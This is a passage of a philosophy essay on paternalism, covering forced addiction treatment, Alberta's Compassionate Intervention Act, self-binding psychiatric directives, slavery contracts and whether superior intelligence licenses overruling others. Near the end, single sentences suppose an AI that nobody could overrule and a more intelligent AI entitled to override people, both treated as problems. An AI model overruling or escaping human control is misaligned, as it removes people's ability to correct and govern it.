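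If addiction by itself destroyed the ability to decide about drugs, the woman could not validly agree to treatment either, and voluntary clinics would have no valid consent from their patients. A defender of the soft reading can answer that craving pushes only toward drug use. When she asks for treatment, she is choosing against that pressure, which is good evidence that the choice is hers. When she refuses, it is harder to tell whether the choice is hers. This is a fair answer, but it shows only that her refusal needs a closer look.

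Many philosophers assume that addiction impairs autonomy only when it makes people take drugs against their will. They therefore worry about "unwilling" addicts, who want to stop and keep failing, but not about "willing" ones, who are content to continue. Henden (2023), in *Addiction and autonomy*, argues that this overlooks the trouble many addicted people have in regulating their emotions, which can also impair autonomy. If a woman takes heroin because she cannot otherwise bear her distress, her endorsement of taking it may not settle whether she governs herself. The danger is that this argument could apply to almost anyone who copes badly. Hanna's objection about distressed choices also applies, because distress alone cannot cancel a person's right to decide.

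The soft reading also limits how long anyone may hold the woman. Following the example of the officer at Mill's bridge would mean keeping her safe until she is sober and out of withdrawal, explaining the options, and accepting her answer if she understands them. This may take days, but seldom months. California now allows involuntary commitment for addiction alone, but authorities hardly ever use the power. *What's Old Is New Again in Addiction Treatment* (Messinger and Beletsky, 2025) reports that most patients no longer meet the criteria once they are not acutely intoxicated, and that there are no places for those who do. Anyone who wants to hold her longer has to show that her judgement is still impaired after she has sobered up, or admit to hard paternalism.

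### Opening options by force

Feinberg's 1983 article helps with the hard reading by comparing a person's mind to a network of railway tracks, with some switches open and others locked. The alcoholic who longs to refuse a drink but accepts it has a locked switch. Drugs, surgery and conditioning can lock or unlock switches, and people can submit to them willingly or unwillingly, which gives four combinations. The examples in the table are not Feinberg's, and they assume that the person is competent.

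| | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Opens options** | More freedom, no violation. A heroin user asks for buprenorphine. | More freedom, but a violation. A court forces buprenorphine on a user who refuses it. |
| **Closes options** | Less freedom, but no violation if the choice is voluntary and fully informed. A drinker asks for a treatment that will make alcohol repellent to him for life. | Less freedom and a violation. Officials drug a dissident until he cannot bring himself to protest. |

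Feinberg finds it least troubling to open a person's options with her consent, and most obviously wrong to close them without it. He calls opening options without consent the most troublesome and controversial combination, but concludes that a person's right to govern herself takes precedence "even over" her future de facto freedom.

Feinberg's reasons are clearest in his example of a man whom strangers drag out of a police state. He says the man might resist out of habit or loyalty to his family, or because he really does prefer tyranny to freedom, since not everyone welcomes the burden of constantly having to choose. The rescuers have closed some of his options by force and opened many more, so Feinberg grants that they have literally forced him to be free, though probably not in Rousseau's sense of the phrase. Even if they are right that he will be better off, they have put him in a condition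 he did not choose, and so undermined his standing as the person rightfully in control of his life.

Feinberg treats a person's future options as part of her own good, like her health or her savings. If the state may not coerce a competent adult to protect her health, it may not coerce her to enlarge her options either, because coercion for the sake of her freedom is just as paternalistic.

This verdict applies only to someone whose refusal is voluntary. Suppose the secret police had given the man a drug that made him terrified of leaving. Then his rescuers could carry him across the border, wait for the drug to wear off, and ask whether he wanted to stay. If he said no, they would have to let him go home. On the soft reading, forced treatment would work the same way, and it would have to leave the patient free to return to his addiction afterwards.

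### Respecting autonomy and promoting it

Robert Young, in *Personal Autonomy* (1986), is more willing than Feinberg to override a present choice for the sake of later self-government. He distinguishes occurrent autonomy, which a person exercises in a particular situation, from dispositional autonomy, which concerns how far she directs her life as a whole. The two can conflict. The woman exercises occurrent autonomy when she turns down a place at the clinic tonight, but if she keeps refusing, she may lose her job, her friends and most of her plans, and with them her dispositional autonomy. Young thinks paternalism can be justified when it infringes occurrent autonomy to protect dispositional autonomy.

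Both of these belong to what Feinberg calls autonomy as condition, since they concern how far the woman actually governs herself, on one occasion or over many years. If only that condition matters, Young's exchange is sensible, because one evening's choice is small compared with a whole life. But the exchange leaves out her right to decide, and Feinberg thinks no gain in the condition can justify violating that right.

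Respecting a person's autonomy is different from promoting it. Respecting it means leaving her decisions alone when they are hers to make. Promoting it means treating autonomy as a goal and bringing about more of it. Doctors do both, and they can move from one to the other without noticing. *Ethical deliberations about involuntary treatment* reports interviews with Swedish psychiatrists, one of whom said that compulsory treatment was, in the end, about "restoring the patient's autonomy". The psychiatrists mainly had psychotic episodes in mind. A psychotic patient may have no voluntary decision to respect, so promoting her autonomy conflicts little with respecting it. But if a heroin user is sober and has thought about her decision, promoting her autonomy may mean failing to respect it.

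Suppose that forcing one competent user into treatment would do nothing for him but would persuade five of his friends to seek help. If the only goal were to promote as much autonomy as possible, there would be a reason to force him, which is a strange result. Young's defenders can reply that he has in mind trades within one life, where the person who loses autonomy also gains it. That difference is important, but it means that people are coerced for their own good, which is exactly what Feinberg objects to.

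In a 2026 exchange about American courts that order offenders into treatment, Brendan Saloner argued that such orders can expand freedom if three conditions are met. The treatment must be likely to benefit someone who is chronically unstable, the oversight must be limited and proportionate to the original offence, and the loss of liberty must help expand the freedom of both the participant and the community. Two addiction doctors, Holland and O'Donnell (2026), replied in *Rethinking Mandated Drug Treatment* that courts are unlikely to meet these conditions where drug use is a crime and people who use drugs have little support. They also pointed out that Saloner's evidence compares mandated treatment with prison, which makes addiction worse. Even if courts met every condition and increased de facto freedom, a competent person could still complain that nobody had asked her. That complaint is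 weaker if she has robbed someone, because the state may then restrict her to protect others.

### Alberta's Compassionate Intervention Act

Governments are now writing laws along the lines Caplan suggested. In Alberta, Canada, 1,414 people died of drug poisoning in 2024 (El Fakhry Tuttle, 2025, *Alberta's Compassionate Intervention Act and Charter Rights*). The province passed the Compassionate Intervention Act in May 2025. The Government of Alberta's *Compassionate intervention* says the Act is for people who "have lost the capacity or lack the ability" to make life-saving decisions such as choosing treatment.

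Under the Act, an adult relative, a guardian, a health professional or a police or peace officer can apply to have someone assessed. If a lawyer on an independent commission agrees, police bring the person to a secure centre, where staff manage withdrawal and examine her for up to 72 hours. Then a lawyer, a doctor and a member of the public decide whether to order treatment. For an adult, they must find that her substance use is likely to cause substantial harm to herself or others within a reasonable time. They can order up to three months in a secure centre or up to six months of treatment in the community, and can renew either order. She can appeal and ask for a review, and her case is automatically reviewed every six weeks. Most treatments require her consent, but the Act specifies some that she may not refuse.

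The government explains the law in terms of lost capacity, but these criteria test for likely harm. Suppose a man understands that another year of heavy drinking will ruin his liver, and says the pleasure is worth it. He could meet the test for harm even though his choice, like Mr Roe's, is his own, and forcing treatment on him would be hard paternalism. Requiring a separate finding that he lacked capacity would bring the law much closer to soft paternalism.

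Danger to others is a separate, non-paternalistic ground for forcing treatment. *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?* reports that treatment with methadone, another opioid medicine, reduces the spread of HIV and substantially reduces crime. Feinberg could accept coercion to prevent serious harm to other people, if it were necessary and proportionate. But its defenders would then need evidence that the woman is likely to harm others, and if that evidence were weak, they could not appeal to her lost free will instead.

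It is also unclear how temporary the treatment will be. LiveWire Calgary's *Alberta introduces legislation enabling forced treatment of drug users* (2025) reports the minister's statement that the bill allows indefinite detention. It also describes how Alberta hospitals held a man for more than nine months under the province's Mental Health Act after he came in for treatment when a car hit him. As a result, a judge found that law unconstitutional in 2020. Regular reviews help, but a panel can keep renewing its order as long as it finds a risk of harm, even if the person has regained the ability to choose.

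Nobody had received treatment under the Act's main provisions by November 2026. That month the province proposed amendments to the application and hearing process, and the Government of Alberta's *Stronger protections for Albertans in care* (2026) gave spring 2027 as the date for implementation. Two new centres with 150 beds each are due to open in early 2030. *Sask. delays involuntary addiction treatment rollout to 2027* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that neighbouring Saskatchewan passed a similar law in spring 2026 and now expects to start in early 2027. The Government of Saskatchewan says it will reassess a person's capacity when a panel orders treatment. It is right to do so, provided that anyone found to have capacity is free to leave.

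### What happens after release

*The Effectiveness of Compulsory Drug Treatment* (Werb, Kamarulzaman and colleagues, 2015) reviews studies of how compulsory treatment affects later drug use and crime. It excludes studies of alcohol and of programmes that offer a choice between treatment and prison. Of 430 studies found in ten databases, nine qualified, with 10,699 participants in all. Three found no significant difference from a comparison group, two found worse results and two found better ones. The other two were equivocal and had no comparison group.

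Among 615 heroin users in China, 52 per cent relapsed within a month and 98 per cent within a year, whether they had entered detoxification voluntarily or not. In a study of 2,095 American veterans, 61 per cent of those whom the justice system had ordered into treatment were abstinent after a year, against 44 to 48 per cent of the others. But the mandated group had milder problems to begin with, and after five years the groups did not differ significantly.

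Werb and colleagues did not test Caplan's proposal directly, because most of these programmes relied on abstinence, counselling, physical labour or moral education rather than the medicines he had in mind. The failure of compulsory labour is not a fair reason to reject compulsory buprenorphine, but places that force people into treatment may not give them the medicine. In one Massachusetts study that Messinger and Beletsky describe, fewer than one in five people released from forced treatment said that staff had offered them medication or arranged follow-up care in the community. More than a third relapsed on the day they were released.

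Relapse at that point is dangerous because a person who has gone without opioids for weeks has lost her tolerance, and her old dose may kill her. *Increased risk of death immediately after discharge from compulsory care* (Ledberg and Reitan, 2022) followed all 7,929 people who completed six months of compulsory care in Sweden between 2000 and 2017 and left in the ordinary way. Within a year, 494 had died. The rate of death from external causes, such as accidental overdose and suicide, was 2.6 to 3.7 times as high in the first two weeks as in later periods. Only people under about 36 showed this early peak. The study compares periods after release, so it shows when people are in most danger but not whether they would have lived longer without compulsory care. Another Swedish study, *Compulsory care of individuals with severe substance use disorders*, notes that courts tend to send the most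 severe cases to compulsory care.

The newest Massachusetts figures, from August 2026, address this problem by comparing the same people's outcomes after involuntary and voluntary treatment. State law allows a judge to commit someone for up to 90 days if their addiction makes serious harm likely. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health identified 5,912 adults with opioid addiction who had received both kinds of treatment, at least 90 days apart. In the three months after involuntary treatment, 11.8 per cent had a nonfatal overdose, compared with 9.3 per cent after voluntary treatment. This comparison removes differences between people, but the same person may have been in worse condition when committed, since relatives may go to court when someone is at their worst.

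A second analysis in the same brief, covering people who had survived an overdose, is more favourable to compulsion. Of the 1,893 who entered involuntary treatment within two weeks, 3.3 per cent died in the next six months, compared with 4.7 per cent of the 33,811 who did not. About 30 per cent of each group overdosed again. The department warns that the study cannot show that compulsion caused the lower death rate, and suggests that more treatment afterwards may explain it. Half of the committed group received medication within three months, compared with a third of the others. If compulsion did cause the difference, it prevented about 14 deaths per thousand people treated, which is a strong reason in its favour for anyone prepared to weigh lives against liberty.

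The evidence on naltrexone is less favourable to Caplan. In the department's first analysis, 16 per cent of people received naltrexone after involuntary treatment, compared with 6 per cent after voluntary treatment. Earlier research found that the drug prevents fewer overdose deaths than buprenorphine or methadone, and that more than half of patients never get a second injection.

Patients themselves disagree about compulsion. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Compulsory admission and use of coercion in institutions* reviewed 46 Scandinavian publications and found that many people improve for a while, but that there are no grounds for saying coercion itself makes the outcome better or worse. Many patients called it degrading, and some of them also called it necessary help and a turning point. Good relationships with staff, meaningful activities and support after discharge seemed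 to matter more than whether the stay was voluntary. (In Norway institutions may hold a person without her consent but may not treat her without it.)

A patient's gratitude afterwards is some evidence that the treatment did her good, but unlike authorisation given in advance, it is not consent. Feinberg's man might come to love his new country, but the rescuers would still have had no right to drag him there.

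### If compulsion does not restore capacity

These results don't show whether treatment restored patients' capacity to choose, which Caplan's argument depends on. Researchers counted relapses, arrests, overdoses and deaths, and Werb and colleagues excluded studies that looked only at attitudes or psychological functioning. Relapse is a poor measure of capacity, because a woman in a locked ward may stay off heroin without gaining any self-control, while another may recover her judgement completely and then choose to use heroin again. A better study would test how well forced and voluntary patients can weigh decisions about drugs, once before treatment, once at the end of it and once six months later.

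Without such a test, officials may treat any return to drugs as proof that a person has not yet recovered. They would then be inferring the illness from the choice, which Feinberg warned against. No decision to use heroin could count as voluntary, and "temporary" treatment would end only when the person chose what the officials wanted.

The evidence is still a problem for Caplan's argument. A few weeks of confinement probably do not usually restore self-control, since so many people relapse on the day of release. There is also some reason to expect forced treatment to work badly. *Mandatory treatment for methamphetamine use in Australia* (Coleman, Ridley and Christmass, 2021) reports that people do better when their motivation is their own, and that such motivation is lower in involuntary programmes, although outside pressure may help to build it.

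On the hard reading, the state may override a voluntary choice for the sake of the person's later autonomy. If compulsion does not restore capacity, this justification fails, and Young would have no more reason than Feinberg to approve of the treatment. If the person dies of an overdose because she lost her tolerance in the clinic, the treatment has contributed to the permanent loss of her capacity.

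The soft reading is stronger because it doesn't depend on a cure. Bystanders may hold back a delirious man at a cliff edge even if his delirium turns out to be permanent. Similarly, doctors may protect a woman whose refusal isn't really hers, whether or not she recovers. But they would be doing it for her safety, and would have to justify it as they would the treatment of any patient who lacks capacity. They would need to show that the treatment is likely to keep her alive, that nothing less restrictive would work, and that they have given proper weight to what she wants, as the judge did for Mr B. The lower death rate among overdose survivors in Massachusetts would support their case, but the danger in the fortnight after release would weaken it unless she left with medication and somewhere to go.

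It also matters whether she could have had treatment by asking for it. Messinger and Beletsky report that people in Massachusetts sometimes volunteer for commitment because they cannot get help any other way, and that buprenorphine and methadone reduce deaths from all causes by more than half. Giving these medicines to people who want them opens options with consent, the combination Feinberg found least troubling. Alberta describes its new law as a last resort, and says the province has added 10,000 publicly funded treatment places and expanded same-day access to medication. If a person there can walk into a clinic and start buprenorphine that afternoon, her refusal gives a panel much better evidence of what she wants than it would if the clinic had a three-month waiting list.

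## Choosing now to be overruled later: self-binding directives and the slavery contract

Some people with recurring mental illness make self-binding directives, in which they tell doctors, while they are well, to treat them during a future crisis even if they refuse at the time. Unlike a heroin user whom a panel sends to a locked clinic, they have agreed in advance to be overruled. Such directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after Homer's hero (Odysseus in Greek), who wanted to hear the Sirens sing without dying for it. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any order to release him.

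In a slavery contract, a person permanently hands herself over to an owner. Like someone who signs a self-binding directive, she uses her right to decide today to limit how far she can govern herself later. Hardly anyone would enforce the slavery contract, but it is hard to explain why it shouldn't be enforced without also giving a reason to reject the directive.

### A request for treatment

Suppose that Marijke, a teacher in Utrecht, has had three manic episodes, each beginning with a week of very little sleep. During the last one, she resigned from her job and borrowed heavily against her flat before she was ill enough for doctors to treat her by force. In announcing a series of studies, Ruhr University Bochum (2023) notes that the law allows forced treatment only when there is a risk of significant harm to health, but social and financial damage often comes first. The researchers concluded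 that the benefits of self-binding directives clearly outweigh the risks.

Dutch patients could already carry a crisis card recording what they had agreed with relatives and carers about help in a crisis. But the explanatory memorandum to an earlier bill, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, points out that a patient can withdraw from these arrangements at any time and that the card gives doctors no legal ground for overriding her resistance. The bill therefore proposed self-binding.

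The Netherlands has had legal provisions for these directives since 2008, and its current Law on Compulsory Mental Healthcare took effect in January 2020. Under the rules described in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), Marijke must be at least 16, and an independent physician must confirm that she has the capacity to write the directive. The directive must set a maximum duration for the treatment and the conditions under which the treatment ends. Marijke may later change or withdraw the directive if she is competent then, according to the health lawyer Shirin Slabbers in *De Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*.

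Doctors still need legal authorisation before they act on the directive. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) describes the ordinary procedure for compulsory care, in which a public prosecutor applies to a judge. The judge must find that the patient has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of harm, and that the proposed treatment is a proportionate last resort.

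Dutch law is much less accommodating of advance refusals of treatment. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, a 2025 comparison of three European countries, explains that doctors may override a psychiatric patient's advance refusal if she meets the legal criteria for involuntary treatment. Marijke can therefore commit herself to accepting treatment, but she cannot rely on her doctors to respect a refusal. This should trouble anyone who defends directives as an exercise of her sovereignty, because the law gives more force to the choice doctors are likely to approve of.

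In a Dutch interview study, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) report that very few people complete a directive and that doctors rarely provide compulsory care based on one. Authorisation can take more than four weeks, as Scholten and colleagues note, and in that time Marijke could resign and borrow the money again. Critics have called the whole law a "bureaucratic monster", and Nauta and Meynen report that it has not achieved one of its central goals, reducing coercion. The government has drafted amendments, published on Internetconsultatie, to strengthen patients' legal position and make the law more workable.

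### What people with bipolar disorder think

Few self-binding directives are in use, so the best evidence is about what people who might write one think of the idea. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in autumn 2017. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77 per cent thought it was a good idea for a person to state that others should respect her advance care plan even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness, 10 per cent did not, and 13 per cent were undecided.

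The researchers then studied the reasons 565 of these people gave. In this group, 463 people (82 per cent) supported the idea, 65 rejected it and 37 were ambivalent. Among the supporters, 89 per cent said that their thinking is distorted when they are unwell, and they generally described a definite shift rather than a gradual decline. Only 13 per cent of supporters mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. So most supporters gave a soft paternalist's reason, that they did not regard a refusal made during an episode as really their own. One person who already used such a statement said, "It gives back the power to me."

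About half of those who rejected the idea had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date. Forty per cent said their thinking can be valid when they are unwell, and the same proportion thought that overruling them would be disrespectful or violate their rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic, felt productive and got important things done, but expected a psychiatrist to press for a plan that treated mania as well as depression. A directive written under that pressure would express the psychiatrist's values, even if the patient were well when she signed it.

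The figures need some caution because only 5.6 per cent of the people on the mailing list responded, including carers, and most of the 565 were white British women. The question also began with the claim that "some people" think the statement is a good idea, and it did not mention force. But many respondents knew about force, since a third had experienced detention under mental health law. This experience was somewhat more common among supporters than opponents (36 per cent against 25 per cent), so inexperience does not explain their support.

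Gergel and colleagues think these answers challenge the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which encourages people to plan ahead but rejects both capacity assessments and involuntary treatment. The Committee could rightly reply that a majority of patients cannot give up the rights of the rest, but self-binding directives don't require this, because anyone who dislikes the idea can decline to write one. The Committee would find it harder to explain why Marijke's considered wishes should guide every part of her care except the one that matters most to her.

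### Whose decision counts?

If Marijke is so manic that she cannot follow what her doctors tell her, her directive should prevail. Feinberg compares such cases to that of a man who asks a friend to wake him at five and to ignore his protests. The friend should give more weight to the clear-headed request than to the sleepy mumbling. But if a man is enraged or deeply depressed when he extracts a promise from a friend, and asks to cancel it once he has calmed down, the friend should follow the later request.

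The first week of an episode is the difficult time. Marijke is sleeping three hours a night, talking fast and planning to open a restaurant, but she can still explain what her medicine does and why she doesn't want it. She may well pass a legal test of capacity. Yet she wrote the directive for this stage, because last time everyone waited until she had lost capacity before acting.

According to Gergel and colleagues, some researchers would deal with this problem by applying the directive whether or not the patient has capacity, some would make it depend on risk, and others would treat capacity as a matter of degree. Most of the survey responses seemed to assume that a directive takes effect only when the person can no longer decide properly, and just 12 people worried about how anyone would confirm that. This is more reassuring about full-blown episodes than about the first week, when the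 change may be much less obvious to the patient and everybody else.

For Feinberg, the hardest case is one in which the earlier and later choices are equally voluntary. He concludes that the earlier choice governs if the person knowingly gave up the right to revoke it. He reasons that she is the same person throughout, and that if she could not commit her future, her right to run her life would cover only the present moment.

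Feinberg tests this view on an example from Derek Parfit. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates and wants to give them to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent. Years later, he has become more conservative and begs her to release him. Feinberg holds that she is still bound by her promise. Her husband foresaw exactly this change of heart and wanted protection against it, so he cannot now use it as a reason to be released. She might still give in out of pity if the loss would make him permanently miserable, but she should admit that she is breaking her word.

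The legal scholar Donald Regan suggests that a person whose values have changed enough is, in the relevant respect, a different person, whom others may protect against her earlier self. Feinberg is not convinced, because even a thoroughly reformed murderer can repent of his crime only if he is the same man who committed it. Regan's suggestion would also undermine self-binding directives. One respondent to the bipolar survey wrote of being "a different person" when depressed or manic. If that were literally true, someone who signed a directive while well would be consenting to another person's hospital admission.

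Feinberg's reasoning about the Russian suggests a narrower rule for Marijke than his general conclusion. The Russian wanted protection against a change in his values, while she wants protection against mania. If she reads about a dangerous side effect one calm afternoon and changes her mind, she isn't manic, so the directive gives no one a reason to hold her to it. If she changes her mind after a week without sleep, the mania she feared has very likely begun. Her doctors should then treat the warning signs she listed as strong evidence, and might keep her for a day or two to examine her capacity closely. If they find that she can decide, they should let her go. Marijke would lose some of the early treatment she wanted, but the rule would also protect people who are excited about a restaurant without being manic.

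### Free not to be free

In *On Liberty*, Mill considers a far more extreme commitment, a contract to sell oneself into slavery. He notes that the law in most civilised countries treats such a contract as void, and he approves, despite his general opposition to paternalism. He says we respect a person's choices out of regard for his liberty, and because his choosing something is evidence that it is desirable to him, or at least bearable. A man who sells himself uses his liberty once and gives up all later use of it. His remaining a slave is then no evidence of what he wants, because he cannot leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

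In his essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin thinks that part of this argument is mistaken. The ban restricts the man's free choice to enter the contract, and the man may be right that the contract serves his interests. What he would choose once enslaved is irrelevant. Dworkin believes the main reason for the ban is to preserve the man's liberty to make future choices. From this he derives the narrow principle that paternalism is justified only if it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person it restricts.

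Dworkin then asks which restrictions fully rational people would accept as a kind of insurance against their own weaknesses. They might agree to controls on drugs that destroy the ability to reason, or to a waiting period before suicide. They would also require the authorities to prove that the danger is real and to use any less restrictive method that worked, even an expensive one. But this consent is hypothetical. Odysseus actually instructed his crew, as Marijke instructs her doctors, whereas a man who wants to sell himself has not asked anyone to stop him. Dworkin concedes that arguments about what rational people would accept may be disguised arguments about values.

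Feinberg answers here as he does on forced treatment, arguing that future freedom is only one part of a person's good and so cannot override that person's right to decide. He adds in *Harm to Self* that a rule requiring people to keep as much freedom as possible would forbid suicide even to people in terrible pain, because death ends all freedom. The rule would also fail to forbid some cases of slavery, since a kind owner might allow a slave more options than he ever had before, though the owner could take this local autonomy back.

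Feinberg again compares people to nations to show that a person can coherently give up sovereignty. He imagines that Canada's parliament, following the country's constitution, votes unanimously for Canada to become the fifty-first American state, and that the Soviet Union, the Commonwealth and the United Nations use threats to prevent it. Canada could fairly complain that they had violated its sovereignty, even though they had preserved its independence. If a state can dissolve itself, Feinberg sees no contradiction in a person giving up personal sovereignty.

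The example shows that surrender is coherent, but it makes surrender look milder than it would be for a person. Canadians would presumably become American citizens with votes and rights of their own, while a man who becomes a slave keeps nothing comparable.

Even on Feinberg's view, a person who sells himself into slavery cannot hand over everything. He remains responsible for what he does. If his owner orders him to murder a third person, he cannot excuse himself by saying that he no longer has a will of his own. His duty not to kill corresponds to the victim's right not to be killed, and he cannot give away a right that belongs to someone else.

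### Refusing to enforce the contract

Feinberg therefore needs a reason for refusing to enforce a slavery contract other than protecting a competent man from his own voluntary choice. He first points out that signing one is not a crime and that the state merely declines to provide the service of enforcing it. Two people can still live as master and slave for as long as both want to, and someone who seeks humility or atonement in total obedience doesn't need a contract for that.

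A slavery contract would matter mainly to an owner who had paid in advance. Feinberg imagines a benevolent man who becomes a slave in return for ten million dollars, which goes to medical research or to a sickly widow's children. Feinberg finds this no stranger than risking one's life to climb a mountain. The contract would be needed only if the man later changed his mind and ran away. Police would then have to hunt him down and return him in irons, and prosecutors would have to charge anyone who had helped him. The contract would also give the owner a defence if he locked the man up, beat him or even killed him. Feinberg thinks the effects on other people are a good reason for the state not to enforce the contract.

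Feinberg's chief argument against slavery contracts, in *Harm to Self*, is that it is hard to verify that they are voluntary. Slavery is total and irrevocable, so his variable standard requires the choice to be about as voluntary as a choice can be. He accepts that some people might meet that standard. But tests of voluntariness are fallible, and he thinks that wrongly letting one person become a slave may be worse than wrongly stopping a hundred. The state may therefore presume that no slavery contract is voluntary and refuse them all. The cost of testing is a lesser problem, since the buyer could be made to pay it.

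Taken at face value, Feinberg's ratio justifies a total ban if more than about one in a hundred of the contracts that passed the test were really involuntary. That seems very likely with any test we have. But the argument depends entirely on the error rate. If a better test were wrong only once in ten thousand cases, the same ratio would favour enforcing the contracts that passed it.

Feinberg mentions other possible grounds but trusts them less. Arneson once suggested that people who sell themselves usually have a weak bargaining position, like someone starving who will pay anything for bread. Feinberg replies that his most convincing examples involve idealists and millions of dollars. Another argument is that owning a person is wrong even if that person agrees, but accepting it would mean banning something for its immorality alone, which a liberal of Feinberg's kind tries to avoid.

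Arneson now distrusts this way of arguing. In his paper on Feinberg, he discusses a law that makes walkers wear bright red in the woods in hunting season. Feinberg defends the law without appealing to hard paternalism. He points to walkers who have not thought about the danger, to hospital bills, and to the distress of hunters who shoot someone by accident. Arneson supposes instead that every walker knows the risk and carries insurance, and that the hunters would feel no guilt. He still thinks the law is sensible, so protecting the walkers from their own choice must be a good enough reason by itself.

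The paper does not discuss slavery contracts, but we can apply the same procedure to them. Even if we had a perfect test of voluntariness, and the owner could recapture his slave without troubling anybody else, most people would still refuse to enforce the contract. This suggests that Feinberg's argument from verification is not their real reason. Russ Shafer-Landau (2005), in *Liberalism and Paternalism*, calls Feinberg's case against paternalism the most thorough any liberal has made, but says that it once convinced him and that he is now less sure. The slavery contract gives us some reason to share his doubt.

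Arneson also points out that nobody would invade Mexico to stop its government from acting on false economic theories, because national sovereignty protects confused decisions as well as careful ones. Feinberg uses Canada to show that a sovereign can dissolve itself, but the comparison with nations does not support his requirement that the choice be voluntary, which would prevent a man from selling himself in a panic or based on false figures. Arneson further argues that bans on foolish choices mostly help people who choose badly, who tend to be worse off already. By the same reasoning, a ban on slavery contracts would protect many desperate or gullible people and stop a few philanthropists.

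Arneson's own alternative may not rule out every slavery contract. He holds that each of us is a trustee of our life, with a duty to make something worthwhile of it for ourselves or for others. Someone who sold himself on a whim would breach this duty. But the man who sells himself to pay for medical research may do more good for others than almost anyone, so he has arguably met it. To object to his contract, Arneson would have to rely on the harm it does to the man himself.

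There may be a simpler reason to refuse to enforce the contract, one that requires no paternalism when the man signs. Enforcement becomes an issue only when he wants to leave, and the state would then be using force against a competent adult who is asking for his freedom. A court that turns the owner away overrides nothing the man now wants. Feinberg cannot fully accept this argument because he believes that the earlier choice still governs, and he says that rescuing a repentant slave would be inconsistent with respect for the slave's autonomy. But he also says that standing by may be so inhumane that it cannot be right. This is a large concession, since it lets compassion for a person outweigh a commitment he was entitled to make.

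### Conditions for handing over control

A repentant slave has a stronger claim to go free than Marijke has when she demands to leave the hospital, because he is competent when he asks and she is not. If he were delirious with fever and would want to return once it passed, his request would carry much less weight. Capacity is not the only consideration, though, because following a directive could go badly wrong even while its author was truly ill. Changing the terms of Marijke's directive shows how.

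Suppose first that the hospital could put her to work in its laundry for as long as she was ill. The directive would then serve the hospital's purposes as well as her own. Dutch law requires a treatment plan to state the purpose of the compulsion, and Nauta and Meynen note that one permitted purpose is to help the patient regain as much autonomy as possible. A slave may also have a purpose of his own, such as paying for research, but that purpose is achieved on the day the money arrives, and his servitude after that serves only the owner.

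If the directive had no time limit, a mistake in writing it could bind Marijke for decades instead of weeks, so she would have to show that her initial choice was far more voluntary. She would also know much less about what she was committing herself to. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, Mill says that we should trust people's judgement of their own interests less when they decide irrevocably about a distant future they have not experienced. Marijke has been through three episodes and knows roughly what a fourth would be like, whereas the man who sells himself cannot know what his owner will be like in twenty years.

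She also needs a chance to reconsider. Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, explain that a person cannot revoke a directive in the circumstances for which she wrote it, which is the point of having one. But Marijke can revise or revoke it between episodes. If her last stay in hospital was humiliating, she can name a different hospital or refuse to sign again. A slave learns just as much from experience but cannot use it to change or end the contract.

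The most dangerous change would be to let the hospital alone decide when Marijke was ill and when she had recovered. Her doctors could treat every request to leave as a symptom, and neither the time limit nor the stated purpose would protect her, because the hospital would also decide whether it had kept to them. Feinberg notices the same problem with slavery. An owner who promised wages or decent conditions could break his word with impunity, since a slave has no rights to enforce. So someone independent must be able to check the power and end it, and this would matter even more if humanity handed power to an AI that nobody could overrule. In the Netherlands a judge or, in an emergency, a mayor must authorise compulsory care, and Dwang in de zorg's *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?* adds that professionals must regularly discuss and evaluate it with the patient.

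None of these conditions follows from Feinberg's account of sovereignty, because on that account a sufficiently voluntary choice is enough. They are still worth insisting on, because nobody can be certain how voluntary a choice was, and they limit the damage if it was less voluntary than it seemed. But a check that takes four weeks leaves Marijke almost as exposed as she was without a directive. A better arrangement would let doctors begin the treatment she asked for as soon as an independent psychiatrist confirmed that she had lost capacity, and require a judge to review the case within a few days.

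## A cleverer majority: does superior intelligence license paternalism?

Mania takes away Marijke's ability to decide by altering how she thinks. Daniel Wikler, the philosopher from whom Feinberg took the competence threshold, described people who might lose their competence even though they had not changed, because everyone around them had become cleverer.

Wikler came to this idea by considering the guardianship of adults with a mild intellectual disability. Some of these adults have guardians who may stop them from taking out a loan or spending their savings. The guardians' greater intelligence seems to help justify this power, but some people are much cleverer than the guardians. In *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), whose title uses the ordinary term of its time, Wikler asked why people of normal ability may restrict people with a mild intellectual disability for their own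 good, if the gifted may not do the same to people of normal ability.

### Relative and threshold competence

On a relative conception, competence is simply ability, which varies by degree from people with profound disabilities, through average adults, to the gifted. *Harm to Self* explains that without a particular task in mind, any line between competent and incompetent people on this scale is arbitrary. Normal adults draw it just below themselves, but the gifted could do the same, and normal adults are impaired compared with them. So if relative impairment justified paternalism, nearly everyone could be subjected to it.

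On the threshold conception, which Feinberg adopted, everyone with enough ability for a task is equally competent at it. If the task is reading a bus timetable, a man who cannot work it out needs help, but a woman who finds her bus in ten seconds is as competent as a physicist who finds it in two. The physicist has more ability than the task requires, and the excess gives him no authority over her travel plans. A guardian could therefore have a reason to help the man that is not also a reason for the physicist to take charge of the woman.

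Some writers still justify paternalism by differences in intelligence. In *Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum*, Nathan Cofnas argues that people make mistakes because they lack general intelligence, and not only because of the biases that Conly describes. Cofnas concludes that coercion may sometimes be appropriate to keep less intelligent people from harming themselves. People who reason badly do come to harm, and others can often foresee it. But the intelligence continuum has no threshold above which someone gains authority over others. If greater intelligence were enough, the most intelligent mind, human or AI, would be entitled to overrule everyone else, including people who now expect to have that authority themselves.

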